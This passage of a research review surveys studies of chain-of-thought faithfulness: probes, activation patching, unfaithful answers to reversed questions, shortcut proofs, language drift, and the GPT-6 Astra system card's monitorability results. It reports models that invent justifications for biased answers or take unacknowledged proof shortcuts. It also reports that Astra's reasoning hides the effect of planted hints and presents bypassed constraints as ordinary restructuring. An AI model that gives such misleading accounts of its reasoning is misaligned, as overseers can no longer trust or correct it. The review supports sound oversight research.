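| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answers against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
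| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A value near zero means the two curves rise at the same pace, but one can still lie above the other. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the forced answers stayed somewhat ahead of the monitor. The difference between easy and hard questions is much sharper for R1 than for gpt-oss-120b.

One MMLU question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe was more than 90 percent confident of R1's answer before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90 percent or higher throughout.

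Smaller models seem to need more of their text for the same questions. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on a series of models trained to imitate R1. The probe's accuracy on the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain.

R1 wrote about 2 moments such as "wait" or "aha" per 100 steps in the steadily confident responses and 4.5 in the others. This difference is smaller than the abstract suggests when it states that such moments occur almost exclusively in responses where the probe shows large changes of belief. The moments also did not reliably coincide with a change in the probe's reading. On MMLU, R1 tended to reconsider after the reading had shifted, while gpt-oss-120b seemed to write its change of mind before the shift.

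If the text after the point of high confidence contributes nothing, a model should lose little accuracy by stopping there. Stopping R1 once the probe was 95 percent confident saved 68 percent of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97 percent of the accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, Goodfire reports that stopping early saved 33 percent of the tokens with no loss of accuracy.

A model can still change its answer after a probe shows high confidence in it. In a question about Python, the probe's confidence reached 90 percent for an answer that would have been right for Python 2. At step 38, R1 wrote about how Python 3 differs, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. If R1 had stopped before then, it would have answered incorrectly. Goodfire points out that if only accuracy counts, it may be rational for a model to keep reasoning when it is already confident, and that the word "performative"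 doesn't imply deception.

Forced answering also gives the model a few extra forward passes before it names an option, so the model may find the answer only when asked. The method therefore shows that R1 could have answered a question immediately, but not that it had already found the answer.

### Sub-answers that appear as the model writes them

Arithmetic gives the opposite picture. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, a study that appeared at a conference in 2026, gave models small systems of equations such as

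A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ?

Three worked examples in the prompt showed the models how to write their steps. They wrote C = 3, then B = 5, then A = 6, and solved nearly all of these problems. For every token position, layer and variable, the researchers trained a separate probe on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others. No sum, such as 1 + 2, appeared in both sets, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorizing sums. The table shows the best accuracy of any probe for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, on problems of this form.

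| Variable | Operations needed | Before the chain | During the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
| B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| A | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

Each variable passed 90 percent only in the equation where the model wrote its value, usually a few tokens before the digit. The activations therefore contained the value shortly before the model wrote it.

The 18 percent for A probably means that the probe found nothing. On a shorter version of the task, probes on five of the nine models scored exactly 17.8 percent for the final answer before the chain, which looks like the score from always guessing the most common digit. Probes did better on values that take one operation, reaching 67 percent in a model with 32 billion weights, so these models may have begun the easiest step while they read the question.

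Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching to test which activations matter, using problems with one fewer equation. Patching the chain of thought changed the final answer, while patching the question had little effect. The influence was also very local. To write B = 5, Qwen2.5-7B relied on the line just before it, where it had copied out B = 2 + 3. To write A = 1 + 5, it relied on the line where it had written B = 5.

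These steps come close to meeting all three conditions for explicit inference. They are written, later steps use them, and the number in the activations matches the written one. However, the problems are artificial, the examples in the prompt fixed the form of the chain, and the models have at most 34 billion weights and are not reasoning models. Greenblatt found that stronger models can solve arithmetic problems with five to seven operations without writing any steps, so probing those models on the same equations might give different results.

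### Why a probe can find information that the model doesn't use

The equation B = 2 + 3 appears twice in these problems, once in the question and once in the chain. At its first appearance, the probes could read the value 5 about half the time. But when Kudo and colleagues replaced the activations there with those from a problem with a different sum, Qwen2.5-7B's later B = 5 hardly ever changed. The information was partly available, and the model did not use it. (Models from other families showed a weak effect.)

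One reason is that the model had a better source for the numbers than the question. It had already copied 2 + 3 into its own text, right before the place where it had to write 5. The researchers also held this text fixed while they patched the question, so the model always had the original numbers to work from.

Another possibility is that the probe itself did part of the addition. The activations at "B = 2 + 3" must contain information about the 2 and the 3. A probe trained to predict the sum can learn that larger digits go with larger sums, and will then often be right even if no part of the network has added the two numbers. More generally, training a probe finds whatever pattern in the activations goes with the label, and the network's later layers may not respond to that pattern.

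In one version of the task, an extra equation such as C = 4 + 5 had no bearing on the answer. Before the chain began, probes could read its value in 44 percent of cases, compared with 48 percent for a value that the model did need. Because these figures are so close, the probes' partial success before the chain is again little evidence of what the model was going to use. Kudo and colleagues, however, take the low figure for the extra equation as a sign that the model may not work out unnecessary values.

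Probes can also miss information. Boppana and colleagues first tried simple probes that read one token at a time, and these reached at most 32 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent. The probes that reached 88 percent combined the activations of many tokens. Kudo and colleagues also used probes that read one token at a time, but these probes had an easier task because each had to work at only one fixed position. Their results therefore show that no single activation contained the answer in a simple form before the chain began. The patching experiments are better evidence that the model didn't rely on an answer hidden elsewhere in the question.

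### Comparing the internal and the written answer step by step

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared nine open models on seven sets of questions. After each step of a chain of thought, they used the logit lens to find the probability that the network's layers gave to the correct answer, and counted the network as committed if that probability was above 0.3. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far. Alignment, the share of steps at which both tests gave the same result, yes or no, averaged 61.9 percent.

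The researchers then sorted 168,302 mismatches into five overlapping types. In 58.0 percent, which they call confabulated steps, the probability hardly changed during the step. They interpret these as cases where the model has already settled on its answer and goes on writing text that looks like reasoning. The next largest type, at 19.9 percent, consists of steps with large internal shifts that the text doesn't reflect.

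Two experiments suggest that confabulated steps contribute little, like the decorative steps that Zhao and colleagues found by editing. Replacing the text of confabulated steps barely changed accuracy, while replacing other steps lowered it more. Accuracy was also 7.8 points higher when the chain was cut at a confabulated step than when it was cut at a random one. Position could explain part of this difference if confabulated steps tend to occur late, when more of the solution is already written.

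The measurement still doesn't fully support the label "confabulated". A step gets this label if the two tests disagree and the internal signal stays flat, which includes steps where the text has already given the answer but the logit lens doesn't detect it. About 85 percent of confabulated steps occurred without what the paper calls premature convergence, in which the internal answer becomes fixed at least two steps before the text states it. So the 58 percent is not the share of mismatches in which the answer was shown to be present internally before it appeared in the text.

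Alignment varied far more between sets of questions than between models. It ranged from 70 to 81 percent on GPQA-Diamond and from 4 to 37 percent on ProsQA, Hao and colleagues' set of puzzles about made-up categories. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, four models scored about 90 percent and the other five scored between 13 and 25. Qwen2.5 scored 90 percent with 7 billion weights, 19 with 14 billion and 90 again with 32 billion. These jumps look more like an effect of the measuring method than a difference in how the models reason.

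Training on a reasoning model's output changed the kind of mismatch between the internal signal and the text more than the amount. In the 32-billion-weight model, Li and colleagues found that the share of confabulated steps fell from 57.6 to 37.4 percent after such training, while confident disagreements rose from 7.1 to 28.9 percent.

### Comparing internal features with the visible text

Two methods from autumn 2026 look at more than the final answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. They recorded the features at the point where a model gives its answer, once without a chain of thought and once after one, and kept only the questions on which both answers agreed. Then they removed the features that the two runs shared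 from the direct run and measured the effect on the answer's probability p:

Δp = p(all features) − p(shared features removed)

In five models with up to nine billion weights, removing the shared features lowered the answer's probability far more than removing the same number of other features. So the features that remain active after a chain of thought include most of those that support the direct answer. But the amount of overlap was a poor predictor of the size of the effect. A question with above-average overlap was only 8 percent more likely than usual to show an above-average effect. As with probes, finding the same features in both runs doesn't establish how much the answer depends on them.

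Some of the influential features had no counterpart in the written reasoning. For a question about the decline of Chinese folk art, Gemma-2-9B's shared features included one for Chinese names in Latin letters and another for logic questions in translated Chinese, neither of which appeared in the written reasoning.

The researchers treat a high Δp as a sign of faithfulness, which is debatable. A high score shows that the model reaches its answer in a similar way with and without written steps. If the steps let a model do something it can't do in one pass, the two runs should differ, and a low score would not be evidence that the steps are unfaithful. Because the study left out questions where the written steps changed the answer, it provides little evidence about the cases in which they matter most.

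The other method, VERITAS, tries to detect unfaithful chains automatically. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, turn activations into words with the Jacobian lens. Like the logit lens, it lists likely words for each layer, but it first estimates how a change in that layer would affect what the model writes now and later. They compared pairs of faithful and unfaithful chains on the same question and collected the words that best separate them. They then trained a simple classifier on how strongly these words show up in each layer and at each stage of a chain.

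In faithful chains, the internal words stayed close to the content of the question, and words about checking became more common toward the end. In unfaithful chains, words about explaining and reporting became dominant early. VERITAS reached an average balanced accuracy of 0.75 for chains written by Qwen3 and 0.74 for those by Llama 3.1. Guessing gives 0.5. The best competing methods reached 0.66 and 0.64. A language model that read only Qwen3's text scored between 0.44 and 0.67, depending on the set of questions.

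The activations therefore contain evidence about faithfulness that a reader of the text misses. But the detector's balanced accuracy is 0.75, so it still misjudges about a quarter of chains. It also learned from examples already labeled as faithful or unfaithful, so it can be no better than those labels.

### Whether task difficulty explains the differences

Boppana and colleagues attribute their results to question difficulty, explaining that a large model has the answer to an easy question before it starts to write but needs its text to answer a hard one. They also cite 2025 experiments by Kyle Cox, in which a probe could predict a model's answers to sports questions from the prompt alone but did poorly on a logical deduction task. Kudo and colleagues' findings fit this account, because small models can't do three additions in a row while they read a question.

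The relevant difficulty depends on the model. The same MMLU questions were easy for R1, which has 671 billion weights, and hard for its imitator, which has 1.5 billion. The deciding factor seems to be whether the model can reach the answer in a single pass.

The step-by-step comparison is harder to reconcile with the idea that models need their text for hard problems. Li and colleagues found that confabulated steps were the most common mismatch on both easy and hard questions. Alignment also tended to be lowest where written reasoning improved accuracy the most, with a correlation of −0.42, which is the reverse of what one would expect if the idea were right. However, the correlation depends heavily on ProsQA, and a rank-based version was weaker and not statistically significant.

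Much of the conflict disappears if we distinguish finding the answer from stopping, because a chain of thought can be necessary even if most of it comes after the model has found the answer. Suppose a model needs five written steps to solve a puzzle, then checks and rephrases its work, and states the answer only at step 20. Its internal and written answers disagree from step 5 to step 19, so alignment is 25 percent, but the model would have failed without the first five steps.

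The chains in the arithmetic study had no such tail, because the examples in the prompt taught the models to stop as soon as they had the result. R1 had no such instruction, and on easy questions nearly all of its text could be tail. Difficulty would then explain how soon a model has its answer, but not how long it keeps writing. To test this, researchers could check whether the model can answer each question without writing any text, then measure separately when the answer appears inside the network and when the writing ends. Li and colleagues compared the benefit of written reasoning with alignment only for whole sets of questions, which mixes the two effects.

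## Observations of the reasoning that deployed models write

The weights of most commercial models are private, so outsiders can't examine the activations. But they can ask ordinary questions and compare the answers. Even without planted hints or edited text, this sometimes exposes a mismatch between the reasoning a model writes and how it reaches its answers.

### The same answer to opposite questions

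*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of questions that differ only in the order of two names. In one pair, the questions were whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The river is in India and Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina, so the right answers are no and yes.

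Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, in one case on the grounds that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. It answered no to the second question in 126 of 200, in one case on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either argument might convince a reader who saw it alone. Together they suggest that the model was biased toward answering no and generated a justification for that answer.

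The 2026 version of the study covers 15 models and 4,834 pairs of questions about facts such as locations, book lengths and film release dates. Each model answered every question ten times, with an instruction to reason step by step. A pair counts as unfaithful if it meets three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differs by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to all questions of that type lean at least 5 percent toward yes or toward no.
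- The question it does worse on is the one whose right answer goes against that lean.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

The 0.04 percent rate represents two pairs and comes from a version of Claude that could think for up to 1,024 tokens. The rate was slightly higher with a limit of 64,000 tokens. The version with the lower limit more often replied that it lacked the information, while the other made up reasons for answering yes or no.

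A different order of names might also lead a model to recall different facts, in which case its reasoning could accurately reflect what it recalled, even if the facts were wrong. Models did often change the facts, for example by giving the same film two release dates. Among the models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, a median of 52 percent of those pairs had different facts but the same argument. In another 18 percent, the model kept its facts and changed its argument, which faulty recall can't explain. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that probes could partly predict the model's bias toward yes or no before the reasoning began.

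A low rate doesn't show that a model's reasoning is faithful. If a model has learned the facts well enough to answer both questions correctly, the test can't flag the pair, however the model reached its answers. Ambiguous questions are also a problem. Rates in an earlier version of the study ran from 3.2 to 19.6 percent and fell after the researchers removed such questions. They estimate that about 2 percent of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous, so ambiguity may explain Claude's two pairs.

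### Gaps in mathematical arguments

In a separate experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues looked for correct answers with bad arguments. They gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, and kept only the solutions with a correct final answer. They used language models to pick out the steps each argument depended on and check them for obvious, unacknowledged breaks in logic. The researchers then reviewed the flagged solutions by hand.

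In one problem, the task is to find every n for which some positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. The only answer is n = 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode off, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every larger n, but its text contains no such examination.

Reasoning models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba all took fewer of these shortcuts than ordinary models from the same companies. The overall gap was about 17 percentage points. Shortcuts are evidently more likely on some problems than on others. When the models retried the affected problems, 65 percent of the new solutions contained a shortcut, compared with the usual 19 percent.

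In such cases the written argument can't be the full reason for the answer, because the answer doesn't follow from it. The model may have guessed from a pattern or remembered the result. Shortcuts also appeared on the 2024 exam, which came out after the models' training data ended, so memory doesn't explain all of them. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for rejecting bad answers than for certifying good ones.

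### Longer chains and stranger prose

The chains of thought that Lanham and colleagues edited in 2023 averaged about four sentences. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 chains from 12 open models. Average length ranged from 686 tokens for Gemma-3-12B to 5,716 for Nvidia's OpenReasoning-32B. The trend toward longer chains has since partly reversed. Raschka points out that GPT-6 Astra reaches the same accuracy as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer tokens.

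Roytburg and colleagues also tested how much a chain helps weaker models. They gave two small models the opening part of a chain, up to the whole chain, and measured how often the small models then found the right answer. The most accurate of the 12 models that wrote the chains, gpt-oss-120b, came 11th on this measure. A strong model can skip steps that it handles in its activations. More accurate models tended to write chains that were less useful to the small models, but the correlation was weak (−0.39), and Kimi-K2-Thinking, among the most accurate, wrote the most useful chains.

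Some reasoning has also moved away from ordinary prose. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reprints an extreme sample from METR's evaluation of GPT-5, in which the model was planning code and wrote fragments such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." The paper also cites a 2025 study by Arun Jose, in which removing the illegible parts of a chain of thought considerably lowered performance. If that result holds, the models were using text that had lost its ordinary meaning, like the invented tokens of Ramji and colleagues.

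Sullivan and Koller prove that reinforcement learning puts no limit on such drift when it rewards only the final answer, because the chain of thought can change in any way that doesn't change the answers. Training on fixed written examples does limit it. They also prove that capping the drift caps the reward a model can reach, and infer that keeping reasoning readable may require giving up some performance. The proof gives little support for that inference, because their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the chain. A model that always gives the right answer differs from human writers, who sometimes give wrong ones, so capping the drift would limit the reward even if every chain of thought stayed in plain English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in the proof can come entirely from the answers.

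R1-Zero, an early DeepSeek reasoning model, switched between English and Chinese in its chains of thought. DeepSeek found that penalizing this mixing made the reasoning more readable but lowered performance.

In Sullivan and Koller's experiment, three small models learned to solve school word problems, either by reinforcement learning or from written solutions. Other models then read part of a model's written reasoning, without the question, and guessed the answer that model would give. Reinforcement learning made Llama's and Gemma's reasoning harder to follow, but not that of Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems. Sullivan and Koller infer that reasoning becomes harder to follow when a model learns something new. However, Llama and Gemma solved only 23 and 12 percent of the problems after reinforcement learning, so some of their reasoning may have been hard to follow because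 it was confused. But it was still harder to follow than the reasoning of equally accurate models trained on written solutions.

### What GPT-6 Astra's reasoning discloses

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares its reasoning with that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison uses tests that the company had introduced in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). A second model, the monitor, reads the chain of thought and answers a question about what the first model did, such as whether a planted hint changed its answer or which method it used on a problem. The score multiplies two rates:

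score = (share of real cases detected) × (share of other cases correctly cleared)

A monitor that detects 80 percent of the answers changed by a hint and clears 90 percent of the rest scores 0.72, while one that flags every answer scores zero.

Monitors scored lower on Astra's chains of thought than on Sol's for most chain lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to Astra's shorter text. Astra's chains often omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs, and more of them are empty or nearly empty. In three of the test settings, the difference in scores largely disappears among longer chains of equal length. When both models run at medium effort, though, Astra writes much less than Sol, and the difference in scores is especially large.

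In health questions that include a patient's opinion, and in tasks that offer a chance to do something destructive, Astra's reasoning disclosed less even when it was long, so length doesn't fully explain the difference. The planted information shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent argument for them. Astra's wording could also be vaguer than Sol's. In coding tasks with an impossible requirement, Sol tended to write explicitly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described its workaround as normal restructuring of the code.

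Some of the information missing from Astra's reasoning appeared in its final answers. In the patient-opinion questions and in one set of science questions, Astra's answers mentioned the planted information more often than Sol's did. Even when a monitor could read everything the model wrote, it generally scored lower on Astra than on Sol.

The monitor's mistakes affect these figures. In tests of whether a model should have waited for the user's approval, OpenAI found that most of the misses it reviewed were disagreements between the monitor and the grader. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) notes that a monitor can fail because the reasoning is unfaithful or too difficult for that monitor to judge. The monitor for Astra was GPT-5.6 Sol, which may be better at judging reasoning written in its own style.

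### Recurrent depth or a stronger model

Shortly before the release, The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looped layers. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, reports that OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible. Looped models can write out steps, as the model of Geiping and colleagues did and as Astra does in its chain of thought, so Kahn's claim that a looped model produces no text except its final answer is not true in general. Raschka explains that looping doesn't itself suppress written reasoning, though a model that computes more per token may need to write less.

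Raschka thinks the shorter chains could reflect a better model, which makes fewer mistakes and has to backtrack less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, uses 80 percent more tokens for similar performance, and Raschka doubts that anyone finds Sol much less interpretable because it uses fewer. Perhaps Sol is somewhat less interpretable, since monitors in OpenAI's tests generally did better with longer chains. But *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports that training a model to reason more briefly need not make its reasoning less informative.

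Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also gives reasons other than looping. Better pretraining makes models more capable without written reasoning, and their reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people, tools and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages in training, so it is less clear what counts as the reasoning it wants to leave unsupervised. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* and the system card report that models differ in how far they can control their written reasoning when told to.

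With its written reasoning switched off, Astra could do many more tasks than earlier OpenAI models, including ones that require it to answer immediately with a number. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can handle this way may have grown about tenfold.

Both explanations predict this, because extra loops and better training each let a model do more in one forward pass. Pachocki's statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's doesn't distinguish between them either. The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the time horizon without written steps. At that rate, twice as many layers would make the horizon about six times as long. According to the essay, the estimate is uncertain and loops probably help less than new layers. Also, the relevant comparison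 is with Sol, whose depth OpenAI has not published.

The distinction matters more for future models. The essay quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who worries that a company may be able to increase the number of loops easily. It is unclear whether more loops would help, since the largest looped model in the published research that the essay reviews uses only two.

To separate the causes, someone would have to train the same model with and without loops on the same data, then compare the chains at equal accuracy. Astra and Sol don't provide this comparison, because they also differ in training data and in how OpenAI graded their behavior.

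### What outsiders can see

Most users never see the text that these tests measure. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of their study because the companies provide only summaries of the reasoning. A summary may be fluent even when the original reasoning is not.

Pachocki writes that OpenAI has hidden its models' raw reasoning since o1-preview, mainly to protect it from pressure to supervise it and secondarily to stop competitors from training on it. If training rewarded presentable reasoning, a model could learn to write it without changing the inference behind it. Hiding the reasoning may therefore help keep it informative, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether it is. Outsiders also can't check the system card's statement that OpenAI is "fairly confident" that training involved no significant direct grading of the chain of thought.

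A few organizations have had more direct access to models' reasoning. METR (2026) had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve what METR published. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its raw reasoning for two of those days. Apollo could not read Sol's raw reasoning, so it compared Astra's reasoning with that of the older GPT-5.5.
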